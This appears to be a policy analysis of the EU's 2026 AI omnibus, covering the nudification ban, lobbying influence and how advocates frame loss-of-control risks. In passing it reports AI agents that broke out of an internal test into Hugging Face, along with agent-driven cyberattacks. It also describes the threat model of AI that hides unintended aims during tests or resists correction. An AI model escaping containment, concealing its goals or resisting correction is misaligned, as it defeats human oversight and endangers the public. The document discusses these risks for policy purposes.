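The text even presents the ban as a matter of implementation. Besides the appeal to dignity, a recital justifies the ban on the ground that it makes companies' obligations clearer, "thereby addressing implementation challenges". This justification is rather thin, since a new prohibition does not help anybody implement the old ones. It was probably included to answer doubts about whether the ban belonged in the omnibus.

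McNamara called the result an "outright ban" on nudification apps, but the wording is more careful. A provider breaks the law in two cases:

1. It sells or releases a system that is meant to create such material.
2. The system predictably creates such material without much technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse.

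The ban also covers a user who deploys a system to make such images. A general chatbot like Grok would normally fall under the second case. If its provider has good safeguards and someone still gets around them, the provider has not necessarily broken the law, though it must respond. The ban applies only to realistic depictions, and the list of body parts that count as intimate is in a recital, as McNamara himself pointed out.

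The second case is a relevant precedent for people who worry about more severe misuse, because it makes a provider responsible for harm that it did not intend but could foresee. The recital mentions training models to refuse requests, filtering their output and detecting abuse, and developers use similar measures to stop people from getting help with weapons. But lawmakers accepted the principle here for one specific harm, and supporters of wider rules would have to persuade them separately to extend it.

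This ban was easier to add than other safety rules because the harm was easy to understand and had identifiable victims, and few European companies would defend a business built on it. Lawmakers could also add it to the AI Act's existing list of prohibited practices without renegotiating the rest of the Act. Members who wanted stricter rules and members who wanted fewer could both vote for it.

The Grok scandal is the most likely reason for the ban's timing, although campaigners had complained about nudification apps for years. If Spain had drafted its proposal before the scandal, that would suggest the ban already had some support and the scandal mainly helped that support spread to other governments.

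### Why the most capable models stayed out

The omnibus left Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act unchanged. These articles contain the 2023 deal on general-purpose models, so the computing threshold and the duties attached to it remain. The omnibus mentions AI agents only in an annex, which lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that a testing body can apply to assess.

The argument for delay applied to companies with high-risk systems, which were still waiting for standards, but not to model developers, which already had their code of practice. A campaigner who wanted stricter duties would have had to explain why a simplification law should include them, and to answer the objection that debating advanced AI could make everyone miss the deadline.

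There was also no incident comparable to Grok's while the text could still be amended. The July break-in at Hugging Face might have had a similar effect, but it came after Parliament and the Council had adopted the law. If it had happened in January, a government or shadow rapporteur might have proposed a rule in response. Even then, a rule for agents that escape from a test would have been harder to draft than another entry in a list of banned practices, and large developers would have had stronger reasons to oppose it.

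Supporters of the existing rules may not have wanted Articles 51 to 55 reopened for negotiation. Others could then have proposed a higher threshold or fewer tests, at a time when most of Parliament favoured lighter rules. The narrow scope excluded new safety duties, but it also protected the ones that advocates had won in 2023. Without their own accounts, it is hard to tell whether these advocates stayed quiet for this reason.

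ECR tabled amendments to the final deal in June, one of which mentioned AI models. According to Pisonero Hernàndez in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*, it stated that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a product is on the market. The Act already has a similar exclusion, so the amendment would probably have changed little. Parliamentary sources told her that members would not vote on ECR's amendments if the deal got a large majority. At this stage, a group could do little to change the deal without persuading Parliament to reject it.

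Two less visible changes in the omnibus affect the companies that build advanced AI. The first removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice "general validity" across the EU. Lawmakers reasoned that codes have only limited legal effect and do not need such approval. The code for general-purpose models works as before for companies that sign it, but the Commission has lost one way of giving it more weight.

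The other change strengthens supervision. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside very large online platforms, such as Grok on X. It can inspect offices, order access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Commission proposed this as a way to avoid conflicting decisions by 27 countries. People who want a strong central regulator for advanced AI therefore got part of what they wanted through an argument about administrative consistency.

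They got less on resources. The omnibus says the AI Office must receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so this commits nobody to a particular sum.

### Simplification or deregulation?

Critics thought the word "simplification" hid a loss of protection. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl, called the Commission's wider digital omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights" and compared the proposals with companies' lobbying papers. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, said the changes went far beyond "targeted modification". The EU's data-protection authorities supported the general aim but opposed ending the registration requirement and weakening the training duty.

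The Commission answered in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) that the May deal would make the Act easier for businesses to implement while preserving its benefits for society and safety. The proposal's defenders could also point out that, without standards or supervisors, the rules would not have protected people very well in August 2026.

BEUC had five main complaints about the AI proposals. Comparing them with the final text gives a better idea of who was right.

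| Complaint | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | High-risk rules start once tools are available, with latest dates | The latest dates apply in every case |
| Staff training | No longer a duty for companies | Companies must take measures, but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |
| Registration | None for systems that companies consider low-risk | Companies must register, but with less information |
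| Small mid-caps | Same lighter regime as small firms in several areas | Largely kept |
| Sensitive data | More companies may use it to detect bias | Kept, but only where "strictly necessary" |

Critics won partial concessions on training, registration and sensitive data. For example, a company that decides its recruitment software is not high-risk still has to register it in a public database, where journalists and trade unions can find it. But the company no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons, so authorities can ask for the full assessment but outsiders can't see why the company reached that decision.

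"Technical" is a poor description of the delay, because the delay postpones legal protection for people whom AI systems assess for jobs, loans or school places, and the exception for older systems could make part of that postponement permanent. "Deregulation" is also a poor description of the law, which adds two bans and gives the AI Office stronger powers. The high-risk requirements mostly survive, so the law's effect depends largely on whether they start in December 2027 or the Commission proposes another delay.

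The law's two rapporteurs described it differently. On the day of the final vote, Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the European Parliament's press release. McNamara stressed that the omnibus preserved the Act's architecture and strengthened protection where possible. Both descriptions are defensible, and together they probably helped the law win support from different groups.

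The Commission will next examine the combined effect of the EU's digital laws on companies in a wider "fitness check". The consultation for it closed on 11 March 2026, before the summer's incidents with advanced models. If the check leads to new proposals, the Commission will again choose which articles to open to amendment, and this time it could include those on systemic risk.

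## Who gets access and how much influence it brings

The watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the digital omnibus an attack on digital rights. To support that charge, they count the technology industry's meetings, staff and spending, and compare its papers with the Commission's text. The counts show fairly well who gets access to EU institutions, but it is much harder to show, with either the counts or the comparisons, that access changed a law.

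### What officials want from a visitor

Political scientists often describe access as an exchange. Officials cannot meet everyone who asks, so they favour visitors who bring something they need, such as technical knowledge, political support or signs of public backing. In return, the visitor gets to make a case. Pieter Bouwen applied this idea to the EU in *Corporate Lobbying in the European Union* (2002) and argued that the institutions want different things from lobbyists because they have different jobs.

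The Commission writes the first draft, so it mostly needs technical knowledge. It has limited means of acquiring this itself and has come to rely on private interests, as Ruohonen explains in *David and Goliath* (2019). Members of Parliament start from a finished proposal, must find votes for any change, and later face voters, so they care more about who would gain or lose and who would back them. Bouwen therefore expected large companies to have the best access to the Commission, and European associations, which represent an industry in many countries, to have the best access to Parliament. His interviews about financial services broadly confirmed this for Parliament.

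If a firm that tests AI models wants the law to require outside testing, an official at the AI Office will probably ask how long a test takes, what it costs and how often it raises a false alarm. A shadow rapporteur is more likely to ask which governments support the idea, whether companies in their own country would have to pay, and whether the firm has brought a draft amendment.

The 2023 meetings on AI fit this theory, since corporate interests accounted for 86% of those at the top of the Commission and 66% of those in Parliament. But the gap may also reflect who asked for meetings.

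Political support can also explain access. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, counts one meeting between Meta and a far-right member of Parliament in the 2019–2024 term and 38 in the first year and a half of the next. It classes ECR, the Patriots and ESN as far right. Those groups had gained seats and supported deregulation, so they had more to offer Meta. Whatever Meta asked of them, ECR and the Patriots lost every recorded vote on their own amendments to the AI omnibus in March 2026.

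### Spending, staff and meetings

Organisations that lobby the EU declare their budgets, staff and aims in a transparency register. In October 2025 the two watchdogs published an analysis of the entries of 733 digital industry companies and associations, a count taken from TechCentral.ie (2025). The spending figures below come from Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), and the rest from Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

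| Digital industry | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared yearly spending | €97 million (2021), €113 million (2023) | €151 million |
| Lobbyists, as full-time posts | 699 (2023) | 890 |
| Lobbyists with access badges for Parliament | – | 437 |
| Declared meetings with the Commission, January–June | – | 146 |
| Declared meetings with members of Parliament, January–June | – | 232 |

That is about three meetings every working day. AI was the most common subject, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025* reports that Amazon took part in 43 of the Commission meetings and Apple in 29.

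Ten corporations account for about a third of the total lobbying spending, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*. The other 723 organisations spend an average of roughly €140,000 a year, enough for one or two employees. Ruohonen found that business and civil-society groups that lobbied on privacy had similar average budgets and staff, but the business groups' totals were far larger because there were so many more of them.

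The watchdogs' June 2026 count gives a much lower figure for technology companies, €73 million. This does not mean that spending halved, because the count includes only organisations that spend at least €1 million a year. Technology still came first, ahead of finance with €66.7 million and energy with €52 million, according to Japan Today's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026).

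These totals don't show spending on AI separately, because each organisation declares one budget for all its EU lobbying. They also exclude civil-society and AI-safety groups, so the 2023 shares of meetings are still the better guide to how access to AI files is split between types of organisation.

### What the disclosures miss

Companies declare their lobbying spending as a range, and the watchdogs nearly always used the lowest value, so the true total is probably higher. Organisations choose how much to disclose about most other things, with little oversight, and it is hard to find out which MEPs or laws they targeted and what they wanted, as Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues note in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023). Foreign governments do not have to register, so these totals do not reflect the American administration's pressure on the EU's AI rules.

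Commissioners, their staff, senior officials and the members who steer a law through Parliament must publish their meetings with lobbyists, but junior officials, who write much of the text, need not. An entry normally gives a date, names and a subject, but not what anyone asked for. It also leaves out the participants' earlier careers. Transparency International EU complains in its *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* that a rapporteur on the digital omnibus did not declare her past work at Meta as a potential conflict of interest.

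Some consultations leave little record. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) compared meeting records with lobbying positions on the omnibus law that cut companies' sustainability duties. It found that large companies and companies with links to the United States were over-represented in closed consultations. The European Ombudsman had already criticised how the Commission prepared that law, and the Commission is revising its consultation rules. But according to Kergueno and colleagues, the revision sets no transparency or balance requirements for "reality checks", in which officials ask selected companies how a law works in practice.

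### Measuring success

To study influence, researchers need to know what each group wanted and what it got. A common measure places three things on one scale: the group's position p, the policy s before lobbying, and the outcome o. The group's success is then:

|p − s| − |p − o|

If a group prefers a policy at 8 on a ten-point scale, and the policy moves from 2 to 5, the gap between them shrinks from 6 to 3. The group's success score is that reduction, 3. A group with the same preference that did no lobbying would also score 3, so the formula cannot distinguish influence from luck.

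Heike Klüver used this approach in *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), with software that estimated positions from consultation papers. She covered 56 proposals and nearly 2,700 interest groups, and found that a coalition's strength mattered more than any one member's. Coalitions did better if together they supplied more information, represented more citizens and had more economic power.

*Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), by Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall, used interviews with Commission officials to study 70 proposals from 2008 to 2010. Business did worse than citizens' groups, mainly because it was defending the existing situation against institutions that wanted new rules. Business did better on subjects with little public conflict. The positions are reversed in the omnibus proposals, where the Commission wants fewer rules and citizens' groups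 defend the existing ones, so the older result may be a poor guide to 2026.

For AI, there is good evidence of what organisations wanted. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 replies to the Commission's 2020 consultation on its white paper. They left out private citizens, organisations outside the EU and anonymous respondents. Respondents had rated six worries about AI, such as discrimination, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The researchers used a statistical model to estimate average scores.

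| Type of organisation | Replies | Worry about AI | Importance of binding requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs, including consumer groups | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Even businesses rated binding requirements as important, so the main disagreement was about how strict they should be. The gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. Technology companies seemed less worried about AI than other businesses but supported requirements about as much (4.06 against 4.22). But the study had only 52 technology respondents, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

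It is also easy to agree that human oversight matters before the duty has been drafted. The companies' written comments were more guarded. CCIA Europe, for example, warned that strict liability "would have a chilling effect on innovation". The researchers measured preferences and did not try to trace whether these ended up in the AI Act. The replies also predate ChatGPT, so they offer little evidence about advanced AI.

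### Comparing speeches with position papers

Suresh and colleagues tried to find links between lobby groups and members of Parliament automatically. They collected 48,970 documents that software had classified as position papers, from 2,558 associations and NGOs, and 51,432 plenary speeches from the 2014–2019 term. A language model summarised each text, and another program turned each summary into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The link between member m and lobby group l then gets the score:

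A(m, l) = max (v_s · v_d)

Here v_s is the vector for one of the member's speeches and v_d is the vector for one of the group's papers. The product is close to 1 if the speech and the paper are about the same thing, and the score is the highest product among all the pairs.

Two texts can discuss the same subject but disagree. In one pair, a speech supported a data-transfer agreement with the United States and the paper opposed it. The researchers therefore used another model to discard pairs that were more likely to contradict than support each other.

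Nobody has a list of true links between members and groups, so the method was tested against their retweets and declared meetings instead. Given one linked and one unlinked pair picked at random, it scores the linked pair higher about 76% of the time for retweets and 77% for meetings, compared with 50% for guessing. But for meetings, simply multiplying the number of a member's amendments by the number of a group's papers reached 72%, so much of the apparent success may come from active members meeting active groups.

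The method is also too unreliable to justify accusing anyone in particular. At the researchers' chosen threshold, it found about a third of the retweet links but also flagged 5% of the pairs without one. The 666 members and 1,676 groups on Twitter formed about 1.1 million possible pairs, with only 8,754 links. If the error rates hold for all of them, the flagged pairs without a link would outnumber those with one by almost twenty to one. Many of those without a link may still agree, since people can share a view without retweeting each other.

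The results are more believable for whole political groups. Technology lobbies matched right-leaning groups more often, and social and environmental lobbies matched left-leaning ones. But one would expect this from the groups' politics even if nobody had lobbied. Suresh and colleagues warn that a match shows similar views, not influence, and they did not publish the names of matched members. They also left out individual companies, which rarely publish position papers, so the method would miss much of the lobbying by AI developers.

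Copied wording is stronger evidence of contact. Ruohonen notes that during negotiations on the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a project called LobbyPlag found that members of the European Parliament had pasted text from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce into their amendments, but also text from privacy NGOs. Copying still doesn't prove influence, because the member may have already agreed with the sender, and the amendment may have failed.

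### The watchdogs' comparison

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's digital omnibus proposals with papers from technology companies and their associations. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) lists eight major changes, seven of which are close to what the technology industry had asked for. The watchdogs attribute the eighth, on automated decisions, mainly to insurers.

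Their comparison is useful because it deals with particular articles and quotes both sides. But they looked for matches and did not count the requests the Commission refused. For example, Meta wanted a pause in the implementation and enforcement of the whole AI Act, and DigitalEurope, a trade association, wanted an end to all mandatory registration of AI systems, but the Commission proposed neither. They also did not systematically check whether governments, small firms or researchers had asked for the same changes.

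One of the seven matches shows how hard such similarities are to interpret. The GDPR lets people ask a company for the data it holds on them, which can help a worker challenge a decision made by software. Under Article 12(5), the company may refuse or charge for requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". On 16 August 2025 Google asked the German government to support extending this exception to requests that would take disproportionate effort to answer. Germany called for limits on access in a paper of its own. The Commission then proposed extending the exception to requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data.

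This could be Google influencing Berlin and Berlin influencing Brussels, but Google's addition depends on the effort required of the company, while the Commission's depends on the motive of the person making the request. The Commission's text would let a company refuse a simple request from somebody preparing a lawsuit, which Google's would not.

The similarity could also come from shared views. Many employers and banks dislike such requests for their own reasons, and German officials may have agreed with them before Google wrote.

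The texts could also have a common source. Both keep the GDPR's existing sentence and add to it, so a program that compares texts would find a long match in wording that neither Google nor the Commission wrote. The idea of abuse was not new either. The ride-hailing company Ola had used it in court against drivers who wanted their data, and lost in 2023. Dated drafts of the German paper would help settle this, especially if one from before 16 August already contained the restriction.

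The Commission rejected the watchdogs' charge. Inside Telecom's *EU Tech Rules Face US Pressure* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson called the digital omnibus the result of a "comprehensive, transparent process" in which civil society, small firms and academic institutions had equal opportunity to contribute. This reply addresses the procedure but does not explain why the Commission chose these changes. An equal right to answer a consultation is also less useful to a group that cannot pay for follow-up meetings.

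DigitalEurope (2026) replied that each member has one vote and that large technology companies are a small part of its membership, which includes makers of machines and medical technology. This makes it more plausible that at least its own requests reflect views shared across its membership. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which monitors companies' conduct, invited Google, Meta and Microsoft to respond, but they did not.

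The AI part of the proposals has since become law, and the industry got its delay. Industry influence may explain all three proposals, but Parliament and the Council changed the other two, keeping a lighter registration duty and limiting the use of sensitive data. The data-protection part is still in dispute. Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, describes a large lobbying campaign with support from Germany and Ireland.

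### AI-safety organisations by the same standard

There seems to be no comparable count of AI-safety organisations' meetings and spending in Brussels, although anyone could compile one from the same register. These organisations probably have far fewer people and much less money there than the industry does, but some are wealthy. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. That money is for work worldwide, so treating it as an EU lobbying budget would be as misleading as treating the industry's €151 million as spending on AI.

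Some of the donors have a stake in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. Elon Musk pledged it $10 million in 2015 and later founded xAI. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose money has paid for much of the research on severe AI risks, has invested in Anthropic. Strict rules could cost such a company money, or help it if they burden its rivals more. A financial interest doesn't show that a donor chose a group's position, but advocates should disclose these ties, just as companies should disclose their payments to think tanks. Rights groups have funders too, mostly foundations, and the consumer organisation BEUC also receives EU grants.

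People who warn of severe risks have had some access that a count of lobbying meetings would miss. Yoshua Bengio helped chair the drafting of the code of practice, and Geoffrey Hinton spoke to the 27 national leaders in Dublin. Both have scientific knowledge and a reputation that few lobbyists have. They are independent academics, so it would be wrong to count them as representatives of any campaign.

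The watchdogs' method would make some safety groups look very powerful. On the most capable models, for example, the final AI Act closely matches RCG's position paper for the 2023 trilogue. But others had published similar ideas, so negotiators could have found them elsewhere. A fair comparison would also count failed requests, such as RCG's call for an AI Office outside the Commission and the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause.

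## How advocates frame and time arguments about advanced AI

AI-safety groups probably have much less money in Brussels than the technology industry, so more depends on how and when they make their case. They can choose their frame, the aspect of an issue they put first. They have less choice about timing, since lawmakers mostly want to hear about a subject after an incident or while working on a law about it.

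### Frames and policy windows

Interest groups that lobby the Commission stress some aspects of a proposal and ignore others. *Framing in context* (Mahoney, Klüver and Opper, 2015) argues that this choice depends on both the group and its circumstances. An oil company would convince few people if it opposed a tax by citing concern for seabirds, and a campaign for a pause in AI development would convince few if it began to talk only about red tape.

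One group's choice of frame may not matter much by itself. Baumgartner and Mahoney (2007), in *The Two Faces of Framing*, distinguish how an advocate presents an issue from how policymakers collectively come to understand it, which no single advocate controls. EUROPP's *Framing and lobbying success* (2018), a summary of research on 50 policy issues in five European countries, calls the advocates on one side of an issue "a community of fate" because the effect of each one's frame depends on what the others say. Boräng and Naurin (2015) argue that the more interests take part in a dispute, the harder it is to win over Commission officials with a frame that serves only its user.

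This research predicts that advocates will do better with reasons their audience already accepts, provided their allies use the same ones. That is awkward for people who worry about losing control of AI, because some of their natural allies would rather talk about discrimination or corporate power.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives the best-known account of timing, drawing on 247 interviews with people in and around the American federal government. In his account, people notice problems, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood changes, largely independently of one another. When the three coincide, a policy window opens briefly. Some windows open on schedule, for example when a new Commission takes office, and others open after a disaster. Successful advocates have a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem is getting attention.

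Filippo Noseda, a partner at the law firm Mishcon de Reya, wrote to EU officials asking for a temporary moratorium and a security audit of public systems that hold sensitive personal and financial data. The next morning he read about another cyberattack by AI agents, and he wrote again to link the same requests to the attack.

If Kingdon is right, a proposal can fail for years and then pass within months, and an advocate who starts drafting after an incident will usually be too late. Incidents would also affect when lawmakers act more than what they adopt. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 fits this fairly well, because it came after advocates had drafted duties for model developers and before Parliament had settled its position.

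Both theories are easy to apply once the result is known, since almost any successful law had some suitable frame and some favourable moment. They are more useful for comparing responses to the same claim. Different audiences should respond differently in the same week if frames matter most, while a single audience should respond differently before and after an incident if windows matter most.

### One claim for five audiences

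The full claim that developers may lose control of highly capable AI systems has three parts: a system could pursue aims its developer did not intend, it could hide this during tests or resist correction, and, if it were capable enough, the harm could be worldwide and permanent. The versions below are invented, and each starts from something its audience already cares about.

| Audience | What the advocate could say | What this gains | What it loses |
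|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties member | "If nobody can correct a system, nobody can answer for what it does to people." | Support from those who already want human oversight and redress | The scale of the harm; redress comes too late for a catastrophe |
| Internal market rapporteur | "A machine needs an emergency stop that works, and so does an AI agent." | A familiar duty that fits the structure of the AI Act | Dangers before the sale; systems that behave well only during tests |
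| Industry committee member | "No firm will let agents run a factory until someone has shown that they follow instructions." | Testing becomes a service to European business, and a reason to spend public money | Any reason to slow development or leave a system unbuilt |
| Security-minded conservative | "The makers of these hacking agents can't always contain them, and hostile states will soon have them too." | Urgency, money and votes from several groups | The idea that the system is dangerous whoever owns it |
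| Commission official | "The code of practice makes developers assess loss of control. Here is a way to test whether an agent can leave its test environment." | Action without a new law | The question of whether anyone should build such systems |

The internal market version is weak on harm that occurs before a product goes on sale, because product law mostly applies only after that point. This weakness led to a legal dispute in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions, and that experts therefore doubt that the Act covers the incident. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. An advocate who had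 asked only for a better emergency stop on finished products would have no argument that applied to this dispute.

The security version can lead to a remedy the advocate did not want. A member who hears that hostile states will have hacking agents may reasonably conclude that Europe needs its own. Building them would add another developer who could lose control of a system.

An advocate can check a remedy by supposing that the full claim is true and asking whether the remedy would still help. Compensation would not help much. An emergency stop would help as long as the system did not resist it, and independent testing would help if the results were hard to fake. An advocate can use a softer version of the claim without misleading anyone if it leads to a remedy that passes this check, but should expect to explain the rest of the claim when asked.

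### Warning of extinction directly

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most capable AI, does not soften the claim. On 23 February 2026 it held a conference inside the European Parliament with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. The group had first planned its Brussels meeting for the weeks before Christmas, when several speakers and participants could not come. PauseAI reports in *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* that it secured Russell by moving the meeting to February.

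Russell told members that the world was on a path towards losing control of AI, and that governments' inaction might go down as their greatest moral failure ever. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, the organisers' own account, quotes sympathetic replies from four members:

- Ondřej Kolář of the EPP said that "something terrible might happen" if lawmakers did not regulate the pace of development.
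- Saskia Bricmont of the Greens saw political momentum towards a moratorium and wanted to work with company chiefs on a framework.
- Brando Benifei of S&D called loss of control a real threat.
- Victor Negrescu, an S&D member and vice-president of the Parliament, wanted a global approach that the EU could influence.

The organisers chose which remarks to publish, and members who disagreed had little reason to attend. Still, the account shows that members of three groups were willing to be associated with a blunt warning five months before the break-in at Hugging Face. This counts as a public mention on the five-stage scale.

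PauseAI was asking the EU to start negotiations on a global treaty to pause development beyond the current state of the art, with monitoring of computing power and mandatory safety evaluations. The two lead committees were due to vote on the AI omnibus three weeks later, but that law could not include a treaty, and PauseAI's published demands include no amendment to it. A member who left the room convinced would therefore have had to work out alone what to do next. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, did point to a practical source of leverage, since the machines that make advanced chips come from ASML in the Netherlands and use German optics.

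A blunt warning can also be inaccurate. According to PauseAI, Russell said that most experts put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), asked a broader question, about outcomes of advanced AI as bad as extinction. The median answer was 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave a chance of at least 10%. These numbers are alarming enough without the claim about "most experts", and an opponent who checks them could use that exaggeration to dismiss the whole argument.

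### The British evidence

The most detailed account of how politicians react to such warnings comes from campaigners who briefed them in the United Kingdom. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by Leticia García Martínez, describes meetings she held for the campaign group ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three of the lawmakers she and her colleagues met agreed to support the group's campaign publicly, thereby acknowledging a risk of extinction from AI and calling for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told ControlAI at the start that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded.

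García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener will ask how, and a young policy adviser lacks the authority to answer convincingly. She first shows the politician the 2023 statement on extinction risk and lets them read the signatories' names. Then she explains that the signatories are worried because developers train AI systems on large amounts of data instead of writing them line by line, and so understand only a small part of how they work. She ends with a specific request.

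She estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staff member thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and one politician assumed that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. She found it more useful to ask about such assumptions than to add technical detail. Politicians also need to be able to repeat the argument to voters and colleagues, so she looked for phrases they would remember.

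In replies to readers on the forum LessWrong, where she posts as leticiagarcia (2025), she added that a politician's background, such as earlier work on regulation, made more difference than their party. She also listed ControlAI's full proposals, which include a licence for training any model above 10²⁵ operations and a power to prohibit superintelligent systems. The campaign was blunt about the danger, but the statement lawmakers signed was much milder than these proposals, and a cautious politician could support it as a first step.

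The results may not carry over to the European Parliament. Just under a third of the people she briefed sat in devolved legislatures, such as the Scottish Parliament, which have little say over AI regulation. Signing a statement commits a politician to much less than tabling an amendment does, and British lawmakers do not have to agree on wording with shadow rapporteurs from seven other groups. No comparison group heard a softer pitch, so the figure of one in three doesn't show that bluntness worked better. In the same LessWrong discussion, a member of CeSIA, a French AI-safety centre, wrote that the centre was seriously considering testing ControlAI's method in France and the rest of Europe. Such a test would provide better evidence of whether the method would work in Brussels.

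### Less alarming routes

Technical help with drafting probably has the best record of getting severe-risk arguments into binding or semi-binding text. The Future of Life Institute framed its 2022 draft articles in terms of product safety, and the code of practice later included loss of control by name. This approach suits groups with lawyers and engineers, and it works best when an official or rapporteur already wants to act. It brings little publicity, which is a disadvantage for a charity that has to show its donors results.

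Advocates of liability can point to visible victims and offer a remedy that voters understand at once, since companies normally pay for the damage they cause. Liability can also make a developer more careful before an accident. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so it faces roughly the same penalty for a disaster that could kill millions as for one that bankrupts it. The threat of a lawsuit therefore does less to deter the worst risks than moderate ones. Compulsory insurance would help with harms that insurers can price.

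People who expect AI to change society profoundly have most recently begun to frame their arguments around sovereignty. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which a group of independent experts wrote between May and September, asks how Europe can build agency and economic strength and protect its citizens from "AI-enabled shocks". An industry adviser who would never read a paper on loss of control might well read this one. The strategy leaves out several related questions, including how to ensure human-centric AI development. It is too recent for its influence to be known.

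The clearest test in 2026 came in cybersecurity, when an AI company announced a model with unusual hacking ability and Parliament had to decide what the problem was.

### From Mythos to an action plan

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it because it was so good at finding security flaws. According to the Croatian news site tportal, the model found thousands in a short time.

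Parliament's internal market committee discussed the model on 6 May. Anthropic declined to take part, which members of Renew and The Left regretted, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Christel Schaldemose of S&D asked whether Europe could defend itself. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, replied that the EU's existing cybersecurity framework was "designed to be future-proof", although talks on a revised Cybersecurity Act might reveal gaps.

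This committee was also one of the two in charge of the AI omnibus, and negotiators reached a deal on that law early the next morning. Members were worrying about the most capable models just as talks ended on the law that could have changed the rules for those models. The revised Cybersecurity Act was still open to changes. In the same meeting, Hans de Vries of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, suggested that lessons from Mythos could go into laws under review. An advocate with a clause on containing AI agents might have had more success proposing it for the Cybersecurity Act than for the AI Act.

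The plenary debate followed on 19 May, at Renew's request according to *Plenary Priorities 18-21 May 2026* (Beaudouin, 2026). Its official title, in the Council of the EU's *DEBATES taken by the Presidency on behalf of the Council* (2026), was "EU cybersecurity and preparedness in view of advanced AI systems", so security was the subject from the start. Renew also raised sovereignty in its press release, *EU must act on unprecedented Mythos threat* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026), which began by calling Europe a "digital colony", a phrase Axel Voss had used in 2021. The group demanded an AI cybersecurity strategy, faster implementation of the EU's main cybersecurity law and a European language model.

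Most speakers Agence Europe quotes wanted Europe to have more of this technology or quicker access to it. Markéta Gregorová of the Greens wanted access to Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible". Her colleague Sergey Lagodinsky asked for "European AI defence troops", five months before he called for a treaty on restraint in AI. Benifei, who had told PauseAI's audience in February that loss of control was a real threat, now said Europe needed "equivalent firepower". Elena Kountoura of The Left came closest to a safety argument when she said nobody should have free, unsupervised access to models that can attack.

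Benifei's two remarks are compatible, because a person can fear losing control of AI and still want good defences against other people's AI. But they show how much the setting affects what a politician asks for. In February the speakers had come to talk about extinction, and in May the question was how Europe should protect its banks and hospitals.

The argument met little disagreement when framed in these terms. The European Conservative's *Europe's Cyber Wake-Up*, an account of a debate on AI and cybersecurity, says that almost nobody questioned the diagnosis. The May debate does not appear to have produced a resolution, but Virkkunen promised members a list of actions within weeks.

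Virkkunen presented the action plan on 7 July, 91 days after the announcement of Mythos. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, found that it consists mostly of recommendations and relies on negotiated access to American models. It also includes some practical measures. In her speech presenting the plan, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, she announced a secure platform for testing AI by the end of 2026 and common terms for deciding which organisations get access to advanced models. European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources* also lists a pilot campaign to repair open-source software faster and a competition for European security tools, both due in the last quarter of the year.

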